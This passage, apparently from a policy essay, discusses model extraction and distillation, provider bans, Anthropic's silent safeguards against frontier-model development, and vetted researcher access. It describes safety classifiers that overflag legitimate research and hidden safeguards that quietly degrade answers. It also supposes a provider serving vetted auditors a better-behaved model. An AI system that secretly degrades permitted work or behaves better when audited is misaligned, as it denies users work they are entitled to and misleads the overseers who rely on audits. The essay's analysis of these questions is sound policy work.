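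Earlier research on simpler models reached similar conclusions about copying. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats copying as a form of active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. The paper found that standard active learning methods can copy linear and non-linear classifiers, and concluded that preventing this might require the provider to give less accurate answers. *SoK* (2021), a survey of how to govern machine learning, describes a related argument that any reasonably accurate model leaks information that enables copying. The argument doesn't include an estimate of how many queries copying takes, and for a large language model the number could be so high that account limits and detection still help.

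### Auditors, researchers and vetted access

Safety audits and academic studies can involve the same queries as mapping by an adversary, so defences against mapping also affect audits and studies. For example, in September 2024, OpenAI sent warnings to some users who asked its new reasoning models about their hidden reasoning. One user quoted in PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity* reported getting the warning whenever a prompt contained the words "reasoning trace".

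In November 2026, many people complained online that OpenAI had closed their accounts. 机器之心 found that the complaints mostly involved resold, shared or discounted accounts, including some with student discounts, but a few people said they had only used the service normally. OpenAI hadn't explained the closures, so these reports are unconfirmed. In an earlier case, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering, then apologised and restored the account after 11 days. A delay like that could ruin a study that has to compare two models before either changes.

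With a visible ban, researchers at least know that something has happened. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced safeguards against using the model to develop competing frontier models, and said that users wouldn't see when these were active. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the safeguards could make the model's help less effective by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity. Anthropic said its measures against distillation would stay visible.

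Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would affect at least about 30% of their requests, but the share would be lower if they sent more. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the line between frontier development and other AI research, including safety research, is very unclear, and that Anthropic's classifiers have tended to flag too much.

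Developers of open models may need to train on a closed model's answers. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation an industry standard and its use through closed APIs a longstanding grey area. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, trained its Olmo models on outputs from a mix of open and closed models. OpenAI's new policy restricts this further. It forbids using OpenAI's models to write, grade or select training data for a model that would replace them, even if someone else does the training.

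Better detection also reduces customers' privacy. A provider can catch 333 accounts that send thousands of similar requests by relying mostly on volume, timing and payment records. It would have to read and store far more of what everyone writes, including questions about illness or legal trouble, to catch one account that sends 2,400 varied questions. CNAS wants companies to share only signals that leave out the content of prompts, and to protect personal information about legitimate users. Those limits seem sensible, but they would also make small mapping projects harder to find.

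Vetted access could reduce some of these conflicts. A provider would check who a researcher is and what the study involves, then grant higher limits and protection from automatic bans. Researchers could send harmful or repetitive test prompts openly, and the provider would have fewer innocent explanations when an unknown account sent similar ones. Businesses would still send thousands of test questions, so probing from an unvetted account wouldn't always be suspicious.

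Making vetted access the only way to study a model would be a mistake. The provider would decide who could study it, and could turn away someone whose last study embarrassed it. It could also give approved accounts a better-behaved version of the model, which researchers could discover only by comparing their results with those from an ordinary account. Adversaries would apply too, since Anthropic has already found them exploiting accounts meant for security research.

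An independent body could vet researchers, and providers could let those it approves run a limited number of queries through accounts that the providers can't identify. A few thousand queries would be enough to check whether ordinary customers get the same refusal rates. An adversary could make the same measurements with that many queries, but anyone with a single ordinary account can already do so, so allowing the checks would add little risk.
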